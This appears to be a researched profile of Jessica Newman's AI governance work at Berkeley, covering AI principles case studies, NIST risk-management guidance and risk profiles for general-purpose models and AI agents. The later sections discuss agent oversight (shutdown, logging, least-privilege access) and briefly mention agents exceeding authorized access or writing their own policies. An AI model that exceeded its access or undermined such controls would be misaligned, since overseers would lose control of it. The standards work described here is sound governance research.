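# Jessica Newman's work and views at the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

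## Jessica Newman, the Initiative and the 2020 study of AI principles in practice

Jessica Newman is a researcher in AI governance who directed the AI Security Initiative (the Initiative) at the University of California, Berkeley, until at least September 2025. The Initiative studies the security and governance of AI and is part of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (the Center). Newman previously published as Jessica Cussins Newman. Much of her work deals with what a company or government has to do, day to day, once it has declared that its AI should be safe or fair. The 2020 study "Decision Points in AI Governance" is the best early guide to her own views because she is its only author, while most of her later publications have several.

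### From anthropology to AI policy

Newman came to AI from the social sciences. The fullest account of her career is *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Berkeley and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, where she wrote her thesis on big data and predictive health. She also did research for the Center for Genetics and Society, the Institute for the Future and a Harvard program on science, technology and society. According to an early biography, Stanford HAI's *Jessica Cussins Newman*, she had written 18 articles and more than 130 blog posts on emerging technologies.

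By then she was an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from advanced technology, and a research adviser to The Future Society, another AI policy nonprofit. She was also a research fellow at the Center, where her title changed over time. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, lists her as program lead of the Initiative on its page *Jessica Cussins*. By March 2024, a speaker biography from the CITRIS Policy Lab (2024) listed her as the Initiative's director.

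Newman has also served on several bodies that write guidance on AI. She joined two OECD expert groups, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability. At the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, she joined a working group on how organizations should govern AI. She also co-chaired the University of California's Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. According to CNAS, the White House science office and the California legislature have consulted her. She therefore participates in the field she studies, and one of the three cases in her 2020 study concerns the OECD.

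In 2022 the Initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab, a University of California research group on technology and society, opened the AI Policy Hub, which Newman went on to co-direct. CITRIS announced that the first graduate students would start that fall. Newman's former employer, the Future of Life Institute, helped pay for the Hub, and its grant page, *University of California at Berkeley*, lists a recommended grant of $600,000. CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub* describes a symposium in April 2025 at which one of the Hub's fellows presented work on giving users control over their own privacy thresholds, another on the use of AI in legal proceedings, and a third on how to collect reports of AI incidents.

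### The Initiative's first agenda and its change of director

No published account appears to give the Initiative's founding date. The best evidence is an undated entry by the digital-policy observatory Digital Watch, *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, which describes the Initiative as active and lists "Toward AI Security" (2019) as the Center's latest report. The Center published "Decision Points" in May 2020, so the Initiative was probably running before then.

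The Initiative's first agenda was international security. According to Digital Watch, it set out to study how weaknesses in AI systems could affect global security through automated cyberattacks, disinformation and new forms of warfare. "Toward AI Security", which CNAS lists among Newman's publications, fitted that agenda. It proposed a framework for thinking about AI security and compared the AI strategies and policies of ten countries. It found significant policy gaps, but also opportunities for all ten to cooperate.

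The Initiative also began working on AI standards early, and they later became its main product. In July 2021 the foundation Good Ventures gave $25,000 for the Initiative's work on developing and implementing them, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended the gift and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI.

Nada Madkour, who holds a doctorate in cybersecurity, has succeeded Newman as director. In August 2025, Tech Policy Press' author page *Nada Madkour* listed Madkour as a non-resident research fellow and senior AI standards development researcher at the Initiative. A year later, Madkour's own profile, *Nada Madkour*, gave the title of director. Tech Policy Press' *Jessica Newman* still listed Newman as director in June 2026, as did the CNAS biography in August. But organizations often leave such biographies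 unchanged for years, so Madkour's own profile is better evidence of who holds the post.

The handover therefore probably happened between September 2025 and August 2026. No dated announcement has come to light, and Newman's present role is unclear. She was still at the Center in February 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) listed her and Madkour among its authors with that affiliation but without titles. Both also worked on the Initiative's 2026 standard for AI agents (systems that plan and take actions toward a goal with limited human direction). The reference list of *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) gives Madkour as the standard's first author and Newman as its second.

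### Soft law and the NIST framework

Newman's later work uses the terms "general-purpose AI" and "frontier model". General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. These terms are used loosely. Ziosi and colleagues treat "frontier" and "general-purpose" AI as much the same thing, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a single label for both.

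For standards writers, the more important contrast is with narrow AI, which does one job. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk-management standards were written before frontier systems existed, with narrow systems in mind. A risk assessment for a loan-scoring tool can start from the tool's intended use, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't start there because customers will use the model in ways nobody listed in advance.

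Soft law means standards and norms that no law imposes but that courts, insurers and regulators may come to expect. A company that ignores such a standard breaks no statute, but if its product injures someone, a court may ask whether a careful developer would have followed the standard. An insurer may ask the same question before offering cover. Advice can therefore gain practical force without the legislative process required for a statute such as SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

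The most important soft law for Newman's later work is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), whose version 1.0 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as voluntary guidance in January 2023. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, lists the four functions into which the framework divides an organization's work: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and lines of responsibility, and supports the other three. Map means working out the setting a system will operate in and what could go wrong there. Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage means deciding which to deal with first and then acting.

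Under Govern, for example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool would name the people responsible for it. Under Map, it would ask which patients the tool might misdiagnose, and under Measure, it would check error rates for those patients. If the rates were too high, the hospital would restrict or withdraw the tool under Manage.

Because the framework is general, organizations write supplements called profiles that adapt it to one kind of AI system or use. The Initiative has produced profiles for general-purpose AI and for AI agents, and Newman also wrote a taxonomy connecting trustworthiness to risk management. Readers can easily mistake such guidance for a rule. For example, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* states that NIST's profile for generative AI "mandates" automated red-team auditing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) for AI agents, but NIST profiles are voluntary.

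### "Decision Points in AI Governance"

When Newman wrote her 2020 study, the NIST framework did not exist and the soft law of AI consisted largely of ethical principles. She complained that people had focused on what the principles should say and neglected the practices and policies needed to apply them. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, which drew on an interview with her, describes three stages in the history of these principles. From 2016, companies and governments issued about 85 statements of principle. A consensus then formed around themes such as privacy, human control, explainability and fairness. In the third stage, which began in 2019, organizations had to put the principles into practice.

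Newman expected pressure and lock-in to shape that third stage. An organization that had published principles and then seemed to depart from them could face a backlash from its employees, its users and the wider public. Organizations, technologies and regulations are also hard to change once they have settled, so she thought the first attempts at implementation would have an outsized influence on later ones. She therefore studied a few early efforts closely, although the study also listed 35 others, according to Biometric Update's *3 case studies making the case that AI can be developed ethically*.

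Newman drew part of her evidence from interviews with leaders at the three organizations. The interviews gave her previously unpublished details, including the structure of Microsoft's ethics committee. A weakness of this method is that the people responsible for the schemes supplied part of the account of how they worked. Eric Horvitz, whom she interviewed, was Microsoft's chief scientist and chaired that committee.

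Newman summarized the cases in a 2020 op-ed for The Hill, *Pandemic is showing us we need safe and ethical AI*, which is mostly favorable to all three. Her reservations are clearer in *Research summary* (Wright, 2020), a digest written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute by Connor Wright, then a philosophy undergraduate. The exact wording of those reservations may therefore be partly Wright's.

Microsoft's committee is called AETHER, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, says that he and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016; Newman's op-ed dates the launch to 2018. At the time of the study, it had seven working groups on subjects such as bias and fairness or reliability and safety, with members from across the company. Any employee could raise a concern through an internal phone line called "Ask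 AETHER", and the committee then sent a report on it to senior management. The committee's role was advisory. A separate Office of Responsible AI, which AETHER helped form in 2019, runs AI governance across the company.

Newman credited this arrangement with giving staff a way to reach top executives, and she concluded that ethical leadership has to start with them. She contrasted it with Google's AI ethics board, which had collapsed within a week. She also noted that AETHER's deliberations helped inform Microsoft's refusal to install facial recognition in the cars and body cameras of a California sheriff's department, and that its working group on bias helped write an ethics checklist for engineers.

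Newman concluded, in Wright's summary, that AETHER's true impact remained to be seen. In 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud computing system. When people questioned AETHER's influence, the company answered that its AI principles did not rule out military work as long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Wright reports that AETHER never published an objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. The sheriff's case does not settle the matter either, since Microsoft might have refused the request without a committee. Because AETHER reports in private, outsiders have little way to tell whether its advice changed a decision.

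Newman's second case was the research lab OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. The model could write paragraphs of text on any topic, and OpenAI's leaders worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, abusive content or phishing messages. OpenAI released progressively larger versions over nine months, rather than publishing the model whole as developers normally did. Between releases, it published papers on the possible social and policy effects as well as the usual technical papers.

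Some researchers called OpenAI's handling of the GPT-2 release a publicity stunt, and others called it a betrayal of scientific peer review. Newman thought OpenAI deserved credit for prompting developers to consider the ethics of releasing a model at all, which few then did in public. In the op-ed, she wrote that the decision had started a wider conversation about responsible publication and that other companies had since released models more cautiously. VentureBeat noted that in the same year NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, first required authors to address their work's effects on society. Neither Newman nor VentureBeat showed that the GPT-2 release had led to this requirement.

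Newman's reservations about staged release were more specific than those about AETHER. A delay holds back good uses as well as harmful ones. Wright gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who took only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts once the model was out, and who could have done so months earlier. The more serious objection is that staged release hampers outside evaluation. Independent researchers who have only the smaller versions cannot properly test the full model, which may behave differently. Until the full release, only the developer can check whether the danger that justifies the delay is real. According to Wright, Newman accepted this difficulty and regarded open information about AI as essential to the field's progress, whether or not a release was staged. In Wright's account and her own op-ed, she did not propose a way to give outsiders access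 during the delay.

The third case was about governments rather than single organizations. On May 22, 2019, 42 countries, at least six of them from outside the 36-member OECD, adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) explains that an expert group of representatives from 20 governments and people from business, labor, civil society and academia drew up proposals, which the OECD developed into the final text. The text contains five principles and five recommendations to governments. The G20, the group of major economies, then endorsed identical principles. Newman's study gave a new explanation for the endorsement, which was that it would not have happened without Japan's leadership.

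Newman was most interested in how governments would put the principles into effect. In February 2020 the OECD opened an AI Policy Observatory to help them do this. It publishes guidance on implementation and keeps a live database of national AI policies. The OECD also hoped to offer an alternative to "AI nationalism", in which countries develop the technology secretly and against one another. Newman called the adoption of the principles a notable feat and saw the Observatory as a way to ground them in evidence.

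Newman acknowledged that differences in culture, infrastructure and wealth would affect which principles each country could adopt and how. The principles are not binding, so a government that lacks the money or staff to apply them can endorse them and change very little.

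## Trustworthiness and catastrophic risk in the NIST framework, 2022–2023

The AI principles that Newman studied in 2020 left organizations to work out what to do, and the early drafts of the NIST AI RMF had a similar weakness. While NIST was writing the framework, Newman worked on two documents that would add detail to it. She and three Berkeley colleagues wrote a guide to catastrophic risk, the risk of an event with very severe consequences for society. Working alone, she wrote a taxonomy of the properties that make AI trustworthy.

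### A gap in NIST's drafts

NIST raised catastrophic risk in its 2021 concept paper for the framework, mentioning unlikely events with severe consequences and the need to keep increasingly powerful AI systems aligned. It treated these as challenges but gave little advice on meeting them. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed guidance in time for version 1.0, so in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* they drafted some that NIST could add directly to the framework.

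Anthony Barrett, the lead author, was a visiting scholar at the Initiative, and Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral candidate in AI at Berkeley. The other authors were Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The four did not say who wrote which part, so the arguments are the team's and not necessarily Newman's. They published the paper in June 2022 and revised it in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0 of the framework.

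Their main concern was general-purpose AI such as GPT-3, because a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in several sectors at once. They also worried that people would use AI, including narrower systems, for disinformation or for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The authors set ten criteria that guidance had to meet before they would recommend it for version 1.0. Companies had to be able to understand it, afford it, apply it throughout a system's life and combine it with their existing risk management. It had to be consistent with existing standards and the draft EU AI Act. Each piece had to be small and separable, so that NIST could reject one without losing the others. The guidance also had to remain safe to use for about ten years, which is how often the authors assumed NIST would update it.

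Another criterion was that guidance be measurable "or at least documentable". A company that can't estimate the probability of a disaster can still record how it looked for the risk, and an auditor can check the record. This lets companies act on risks that nobody can yet measure. But a company can also keep thorough records of a process that does nothing to reduce the risk.

The authors did not show that their recommendations met their criteria. They called their analysis preliminary and wrote that the recommendations appeared to meet "many key criteria", such as being small and separable. They only kept other criteria in mind as they wrote, including being "actionable and clear", although the paper's title describes its guidance as actionable. They also sent drafts to reviewers with a form of 11 questions, and published the questions but not the answers.

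### The four recommendations

The authors began with uses that a developer does not intend. A team lists other beneficial uses that customers might try, then ways that attackers or ordinary users could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. For each misuse, the team asks whether someone would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack someone else. It then decides which uses to forbid or control. The team includes security, product, policy and ethics staff, and it repeats the exercise at least once a year. The authors cited OpenAI as a precedent, because it listed possible misuses when it announced GPT-2 and apparently drew on that list when it decided which uses of GPT-3 to disallow. They also cited Newman's 2020 case studies.

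They then asked companies to include catastrophes in their impact assessments. Companies tend to assess common events and harm to themselves. They wanted companies to also consider harm to individuals, vulnerable groups and society, and not to drop a scenario because it was novel or hard to measure. They also asked companies to decide in advance what would trigger a new assessment, such as much more powerful AI arriving sooner than expected. They appealed to companies' self-interest by arguing that a disaster for society could also cause a company to lose sales or face lawsuits.

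For human rights, the authors relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' 2011 principles for business. A company would go through the rights and ask, for example, whether biased data could deny people equal treatment, or whether automation could lower their standard of living. It would repeat this regularly, act on the harms it found and give the people affected a way to seek a remedy.

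The last recommendation was that, by the time of deployment, developers should tell users and other affected parties about the serious risks they have found, leaving out details that would help an attacker. After an incident, they should report what happened and how severe the harm was, using the categories of the public AI Incident Database.

### The impact scale

To rate how bad an event would be, the authors adapted a five-level scale from SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to assessing information-security risks.

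| Rating | Expected effect | Example of harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | None given |
| Low | Limited | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | As for high |

The authors made two changes. Where NIST had considered effects on the "Nation", they wrote "Nation or society as a whole". They also added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

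- the same failure in many important systems at once
- other harms that build up across society, such as one bias affecting a large part of the population
- many high-impact uses beyond the intended one, or an ability to speed up the improvement of AI itself
- badly specified goals, as when a simple short-term measure stands in for what people really want.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose at one treatment plant. If the worst foreseeable error could kill a customer, the impact is high. If hundreds of plants use the same system and a faulty update reaches them all on one night, several severe effects would follow at once, so the rating rises to very high. A company that assessed each plant separately would miss this larger danger.

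This rating covers only the size of the harm. The water company must still estimate how likely the error is, because NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences.

One death can be enough for a high rating on the scale, which leaves only two levels for everything from a single death to a national disaster. For general-purpose AI, the authors suggested also estimating possible deaths or lost years of healthy life, which would show when one scenario is many times worse than another. Almost any large general-purpose model also has at least one of the added factors, because it has many possible uses. Developers can therefore use the scale to flag such models, but it is less useful for comparing them.

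### Courts, insurers and human rights

Barrett and colleagues thought the NIST framework could gain force as soft law through courts and insurers. They compared it with NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework and cited NIST's advice that companies can use documents based on that framework to show due care. This is weak evidence, since they cited no court ruling or insurance policy.

NIST's approach also makes it hard to tell when a company has failed to follow the framework. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and it warns that using the framework will not by itself give organizations the right incentives. The framework's online companion, the Playbook, suggests specific actions, but NIST tells organizations to borrow "as many – or as few" as suit them.

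The authors also noted that lawmakers sometimes turn soft law into binding rules. For example, according to Efros' *NIST AI RMF Implementation Guide*, which a consultancy publishes, Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) names the framework as a safe-harbor standard, which offers some legal protection to companies that follow it, and customers demand the framework in contracts. But a law or contract that names the NIST framework does not automatically give force to the Berkeley guidance, which is a separate document.

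The authors' other main argument was that preventing catastrophe and protecting human rights belong together. Harms to individuals can become a catastrophe when they add up or affect many people at once. Disasters often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preventing them also prevents unfairness. The authors also reasoned that if future AI systems are to be aligned with human values, those systems should respect human rights, which countries have negotiated over decades.

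The point about harms adding up is the most convincing. If thousands of employers use the same biased hiring model, the violation of rights and the harm to society are the same event, so one assessment can find both. The point about disadvantaged people gives anyone who cares about rights a reason to care about disasters, but it does not show that protecting rights prevents them. A developer could check a model carefully for bias and privacy and still miss that it could help someone attack a power grid.

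The two aims can also conflict. A company that reads its users' conversations may catch someone planning an attack, but it reduces the privacy of all its users. The authors gave no rule for such cases. NIST acknowledges that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict and leaves organizations to resolve these conflicts according to the values at stake.

People with either concern can support the same procedure. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy and civil-liberties group EPIC, singles out NIST's advice to stop deploying a system whose risks exceed the organization's maximum tolerance. A company could apply that advice to a system that discriminates or to one that could cause a catastrophe. But each organization sets its own tolerance, so people who agree on the procedure may still disagree about how much risk of either kind is too much.

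### What NIST adopted

All four recommendations have at least partial counterparts in version 1.0. NIST asks organizations to anticipate risks from unintended uses, estimate the size of impacts on society and tell affected communities about incidents. It describes the framework as "rights-preserving", but the framework's tables of recommended outcomes do not include a human rights impact assessment. By January 2025, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also mentioned guidance on using AI in ways consistent with international human rights.

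These similarities are poor evidence of influence. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on several drafts, so other people may have proposed the same things. The authors had also built much of their guidance from NIST's own earlier publications. When they revised the paper in February 2023, they matched their recommendations to numbered items in version 1.0, so some of the similarities arose after version 1.0 was written.

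Better evidence comes from UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, a letter that the four authors and their Berkeley colleague Mark Nitzberg sent in September 2022. Some of the exact wording they proposed appears in version 1.0. They asked NIST to add "abuse/misuse" to a phrase about adversarial use of a model, and the published phrase includes "abuse or misuse". NIST also used their clause on tracking emergent risks almost word for word. Where the draft called for showing that a "deployed product" was safe, they asked for "to be deployed", so that nobody would think testing could wait until after release. NIST made that change too. The letter probably influenced these passages, although other commenters may have asked for the same edits.

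NIST did not accept all of the group's suggestions. The group wanted organizations to plan a response to every identified risk, but NIST limited this to risks "deemed high priority". The group also wanted the Map function to cover misuse more clearly, but NIST's table for that function does not mention it.

In its firmest sentence on catastrophe, NIST says in version 1.0 that when a system's risks are unacceptable, for example when "catastrophic risks are present", organizations should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. A version of this sentence was already in the second draft, and the Berkeley group asked NIST in a letter to keep it. The group's members had sent NIST three earlier sets of comments, so they may have encouraged the sentence before then, but the letter doesn't establish that.

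NIST also lists the Berkeley guidance in the *Map* section of the Playbook, among the references on rating the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, as it had in the 2022 draft. For the rating itself, NIST suggests options such as a red-amber-green scale and does not reproduce the guidance's five levels. NIST describes the Playbook's references as "a sampling from the available literature", so a listing is not an endorsement. By June 2026, NIST was revising version 1.0 of the framework and planned to update the Playbook afterwards.

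### Newman's taxonomy of trustworthiness

The Center published Newman's taxonomy in January 2023 to accompany version 1.0 of the NIST framework. She developed it over a year from papers, policy documents, interviews and an expert workshop in July 2022, according to a Knowledgespeak news item with the same title as the paper, *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*. Claude Baudoin, an IT consultant, described the taxonomy's structure in an online discussion, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness* (Roza, 2023).

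The taxonomy is a grid. One side lists seven stages of an AI system's life, from planning and design to its effects on people. The other lists the seven characteristics NIST uses, such as safety, fairness and privacy, plus an eighth for responsible practice and use. Each cell contains the properties that matter for one characteristic at one stage. There are 150 properties in total. Many cells have two to four, and one has 26. Newman also connected the properties to the NIST framework and to standards from bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission.

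The grid can help a team notice properties it has forgotten. Engineers who are testing a model can start with the properties for that stage, which number about 21 of the 150 on average. A company could also use the taxonomy when it writes its general policies, and NIST cites it in *Govern* as a reference for that task.

A list this long is less helpful for making a single hard decision. Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to advise claimants. If the office keeps every conversation, it can find out why someone received bad advice, but it also stores private facts about people's health and money. The office can use the taxonomy as a reminder to consider both accountability and privacy, but it still has to decide which matters more and how much risk to accept. It also doesn't have to act on all 150 properties. NIST does not expect organizations to review or implement every suggestion in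 its Playbook, and a company could treat Newman's list the same way. The company would then need a reason for choosing some properties over others. Without one, it could simply choose the easiest.

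## Risk-management standards for general-purpose models and AI agents

The Initiative's profile for general-purpose AI is more useful than Newman's taxonomy for a company deciding where to begin. A Berkeley team including Newman published version 1.0 in 2023, following up on a proposal in the 2022 paper on catastrophic risk. In version 1.1, from January 2025, Barrett and colleagues list nine steps that every user of the profile should take at a minimum.

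Version 1.1 has eight authors, with Newman listed second, and they do not say who wrote which part. In their advice on company policies, they draw on and cite her taxonomy. As she did, they add responsibility to NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and under responsibility they ask companies to consider effects on labor markets, supply chains and the environment.

### Why model developers carry extra duties

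Barrett and colleagues wrote the profile mainly for the few organizations that develop large, state-of-the-art models. This audience includes developers of open-source models and of research models that never leave the organization, because anyone with access to a model can misuse it. Companies that build products on someone else's model need only some of the guidance, and generally not the expensive parts. The profile doesn't cover small systems that do one job.

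The authors say an organization should take on a risk-management task if it has the information or ability to act usefully, or if it is much better placed than others in the supply chain. For example, a company that builds a children's tutoring app on another company's language model knows who its users are and can set rules to suit them. But it usually can't examine the model's training data, and it had no say in the model's early development. The model developer should therefore run the tests that require such access and take precautions against misuse it can foresee.

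The model developer should tell the app maker about the model's limits and known risks. The app maker should ask for any other information it needs and report serious flaws or near misses, since the same flaw could affect every other product that uses the model. If the app maker trains the model further on its own data, it should also consider the guidance for model developers, because extra training can give a model new capabilities.

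Companies could still dispute who is responsible under this division. After an accident, the model developer could say that it had no way to foresee a particular app, and the app maker could say that nobody had warned it. The paper asks developers to disclose as much as they reasonably can and to give independent auditors what they need. This reduces the room for such disputes but can't remove it, because each company still judges what it is well placed to do.

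Developers who publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, can't shut down the systems that other people build with those weights. The authors advise these developers to offer controlled access first and release the weights only when they are confident enough in the model's safety. The authors expect this confidence to be hardest to reach for the most capable models.

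The advice resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and partly addresses Newman's 2020 concern about outside testing. The authors argue that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights of their largest models, for example by supporting outside audits or releasing the weights of smaller models.

### One risk through the four functions

The nine priority steps cover all four functions of the NIST framework.

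| Function | Priority steps |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk work that the organization is well placed to do; report risks to customers, regulators and affected communities |
| Map | Set limits on acceptable risk; identify foreseeable uses and misuses; judge whether the effects could be severe or catastrophic |
| Measure | Test the model with red teams; track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet |
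| Manage | Review all the steps before each major go/no-go decision; reduce risks with controls such as audits and staged release |

Consider a developer planning a model that writes software. One risk is that criminals could use it to break into hospital networks.

Under Map, the developer starts at the planning stage by listing the model's helpful uses, such as finding flaws in a hospital's own software, and its harmful ones, such as exploiting those flaws. If hundreds of hospitals run the same software, one method of attack could disrupt them all, so the developer treats the possible impact as catastrophic. It also decides in advance how much help to attackers would be unacceptable. The Initiative later studied this kind of threshold in more detail.

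Under Measure, red teams try to get the model to assist with realistic attacks. Their tests will leave some questions open, such as whether customers could bring out more dangerous abilities through further training. The developer keeps those questions on its list of risks even though it has no score for them.

Under Manage, the developer decides whether to continue. The authors want it to decide this before major investments as well as before launch, because a large training run is costly and can itself create risks. The developer can also enlarge the model in small steps and test it after each one, so it can notice a dangerous skill early. If the finished model gives attackers only slight help, the developer might offer it to a few security firms first. If the help exceeds the limit, the developer stops until it can reduce the risk.

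The work under Govern applies throughout. The authors suggest three "lines of defense": the research team, a risk-management team and internal auditors. The research team reports to the chief executive, but the other two report to the board or its committees, so a chief executive who is eager to launch is less likely to be the only person who hears a warning. The developer also records which controls it considered and why it chose the ones it did. It publishes most of this record, but it can withhold details that would help an attacker and share them only with auditors and other suitable bodies.

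### What the guidance rests on

Barrett and colleagues based their guidance on research, comments on their drafts, industry practice and their own judgment. Their industry examples include DeepMind's discussion of possible misuse when it announced its language model Gopher, and the license for the BLOOM model, which forbids several kinds of misuse. They also tried the draft guidance on existing models and published that exercise separately.

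The guidance is realistic because it builds on industry practice, and leading companies have already done parts of it. For the same reason, the profile is probably more useful for raising careless developers to the standard of careful ones than for telling the leaders what to do next. The authors called best practice in the field "relatively nascent" and planned to revise the profile, perhaps every year.

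Newman and her co-authors also wanted the profile to help companies comply with laws. Version 1.1 covers the EU AI Act and the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the same month Version 1.1 was released, and they added a note that they had finished writing before then. A developer following the profile would still have reason to test its models for dangerous abilities, but the order no longer required it to report the results to the government.

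### From models to agents

In version 1.1, the team asked model developers to consider what a model could do once connected to outside tools. The team also added agents to a list of topics for future versions but had not yet written a profile for them.

The Center published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. Madkour, Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote it, and all except Yuan had worked on version 1.1. Raman gave the presentation at the launch event and Madkour moderated the panel, according to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*.

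According to *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, the framework's authors thought that most guidance written for models also applied to agents but might not be enough. An agent's risks depend on the tools it can use, the setting it works in and the other agents it deals with. New dangers can also arise when several abilities combine, so testing each ability separately may miss them.

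A hospital might use one agent to forecast demand for drugs, another to order them and a third to schedule appointments. Even if each worked well when tested alone, the forecasting agent could wrongly predict a shortage, leading the ordering agent to buy drugs that nobody needs and the scheduling agent to cancel routine operations to save supplies. Testing the underlying model would probably not reveal this danger, because it comes from how the hospital connected the agents. The authors therefore recommend testing agents together under realistic conditions, including tight deadlines and partial system failures. They also recommend comparing a group of agents with single agents working on parts of the same task.

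### Autonomy, permissions and responsibility

The paper divides autonomy into six levels, from L0, where a person directly controls the system, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and the user only observes. PPC Land reports that agents at L4 and L5 require emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. The levels let an organization match its precautions to the authority it has given an agent. In a hospital, an agent that drafts an order for a pharmacist to approve needs less supervision than one that pays suppliers itself.

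An agent's permissions matter as much as its level of autonomy. The authors apply the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. The ordering agent might have access to the stock list and an account with a spending limit, but not to patients' records. They also suggest dividing complex tasks so that an attacker who takes over one agent can do only limited damage. A person should approve any message an agent sends to the outside world.

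The general-purpose AI profile divides duties mainly between the developers of models and the companies that build on them. The agent profile also gives duties to buyers and users:

- Model developers build in protections for planning and tool use.
- Vendors assess security and explain the risks of the workflows they sell.
- Business customers put safeguards in their contracts and require vendors to disclose levels of autonomy.
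- End users give clear instructions and review requests for approval.

The duties of end users are probably the hardest to rely on. A pharmacist who receives 200 approval requests a day may start accepting them without reading them. To limit this decision fatigue, the authors recommend sending people only the cases that most need their attention. Automated systems would monitor routine actions, human reviewers would handle anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee would take the most critical cases.

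This arrangement depends on close monitoring. The authors recommend automatic alerts for malfunctions, near misses and unexpected behavior, along with logs that let investigators reconstruct what happened. They also suggest linking an agent to a real person or company, so others can tell who is responsible for it. If an agent exceeds its authorized access, the organization should be able to stop all or part of it, and should investigate the cause before restarting it.

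Detailed logs can become a form of surveillance. The 2022 paper left this conflict between safety and privacy open. The agent profile partly resolves it with a rule that organizations should record only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypt those records, and set a maximum time for keeping them. Organizations must still decide how much information safety requires.

All these controls are voluntary, although PPC Land describes several as mandatory. The authors expected them to cost more than risk management for general-purpose AI, and warned that competition could lead companies to underinvest. They also considered many methods for measuring agents' risks underdeveloped. A large cloud provider may be able to afford specialist testers and a senior oversight committee, but a small hospital would depend heavily on its vendor.

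### How others have used the agent profile

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 commentary from Stanford Law School, praised the profile's breadth but found its controls too static for agents.

The most substantial use of the profile identified so far is in a research paper, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. Catherine Simons and three colleagues at MIT FutureTech turned the profile's priority recommendations into a method for judging companies that deploy agents. They sorted the recommended practices by whether each one affects society's exposure to a failure, helps people recover from one, or makes one less likely. They derived 14 indicators from these practices and added two of their own, on the importance of the settings where agents work and on the use of AI for defense, because they thought the profile gave these topics too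 little attention.

The researchers then applied the 16 indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents gave the strongest coverage to areas where safety also served the company's product strategy, such as verifying agents' identities or selling defensive security tools. Coverage was weaker on commitments that could hurt the business, such as emergency shutdown obligations, public reporting of incidents and remedies for people harmed by agents. As in Newman's 2020 study of Microsoft's ethics committee, outsiders had limited evidence. The researchers could assess what Microsoft disclosed, but not whether it carried out its stated safeguards or had others it kept private.

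This study shows that researchers found the profile specific enough to build on, but not that Microsoft adopted it. Commercial citations are even weaker evidence of adoption. Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026), a vendor's blog post, recommends two starting points for companies assessing agents: the profile and guidance from US security agencies. Some developers of large models also commented on drafts of the earlier general-purpose AI profile, but a company can comment on a standard without following it. Convincing evidence would be a developer's own procedures that include the steps, especially if the developer could show that it delayed or changed a release because of them.

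### NIST's own work on agents

NIST began a separate program on agents the same month the Berkeley profile appeared. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out plans for open protocols that let agents work together, research on security and identity, and voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards. At the launch, NIST said guidelines and other results would follow in the coming months.

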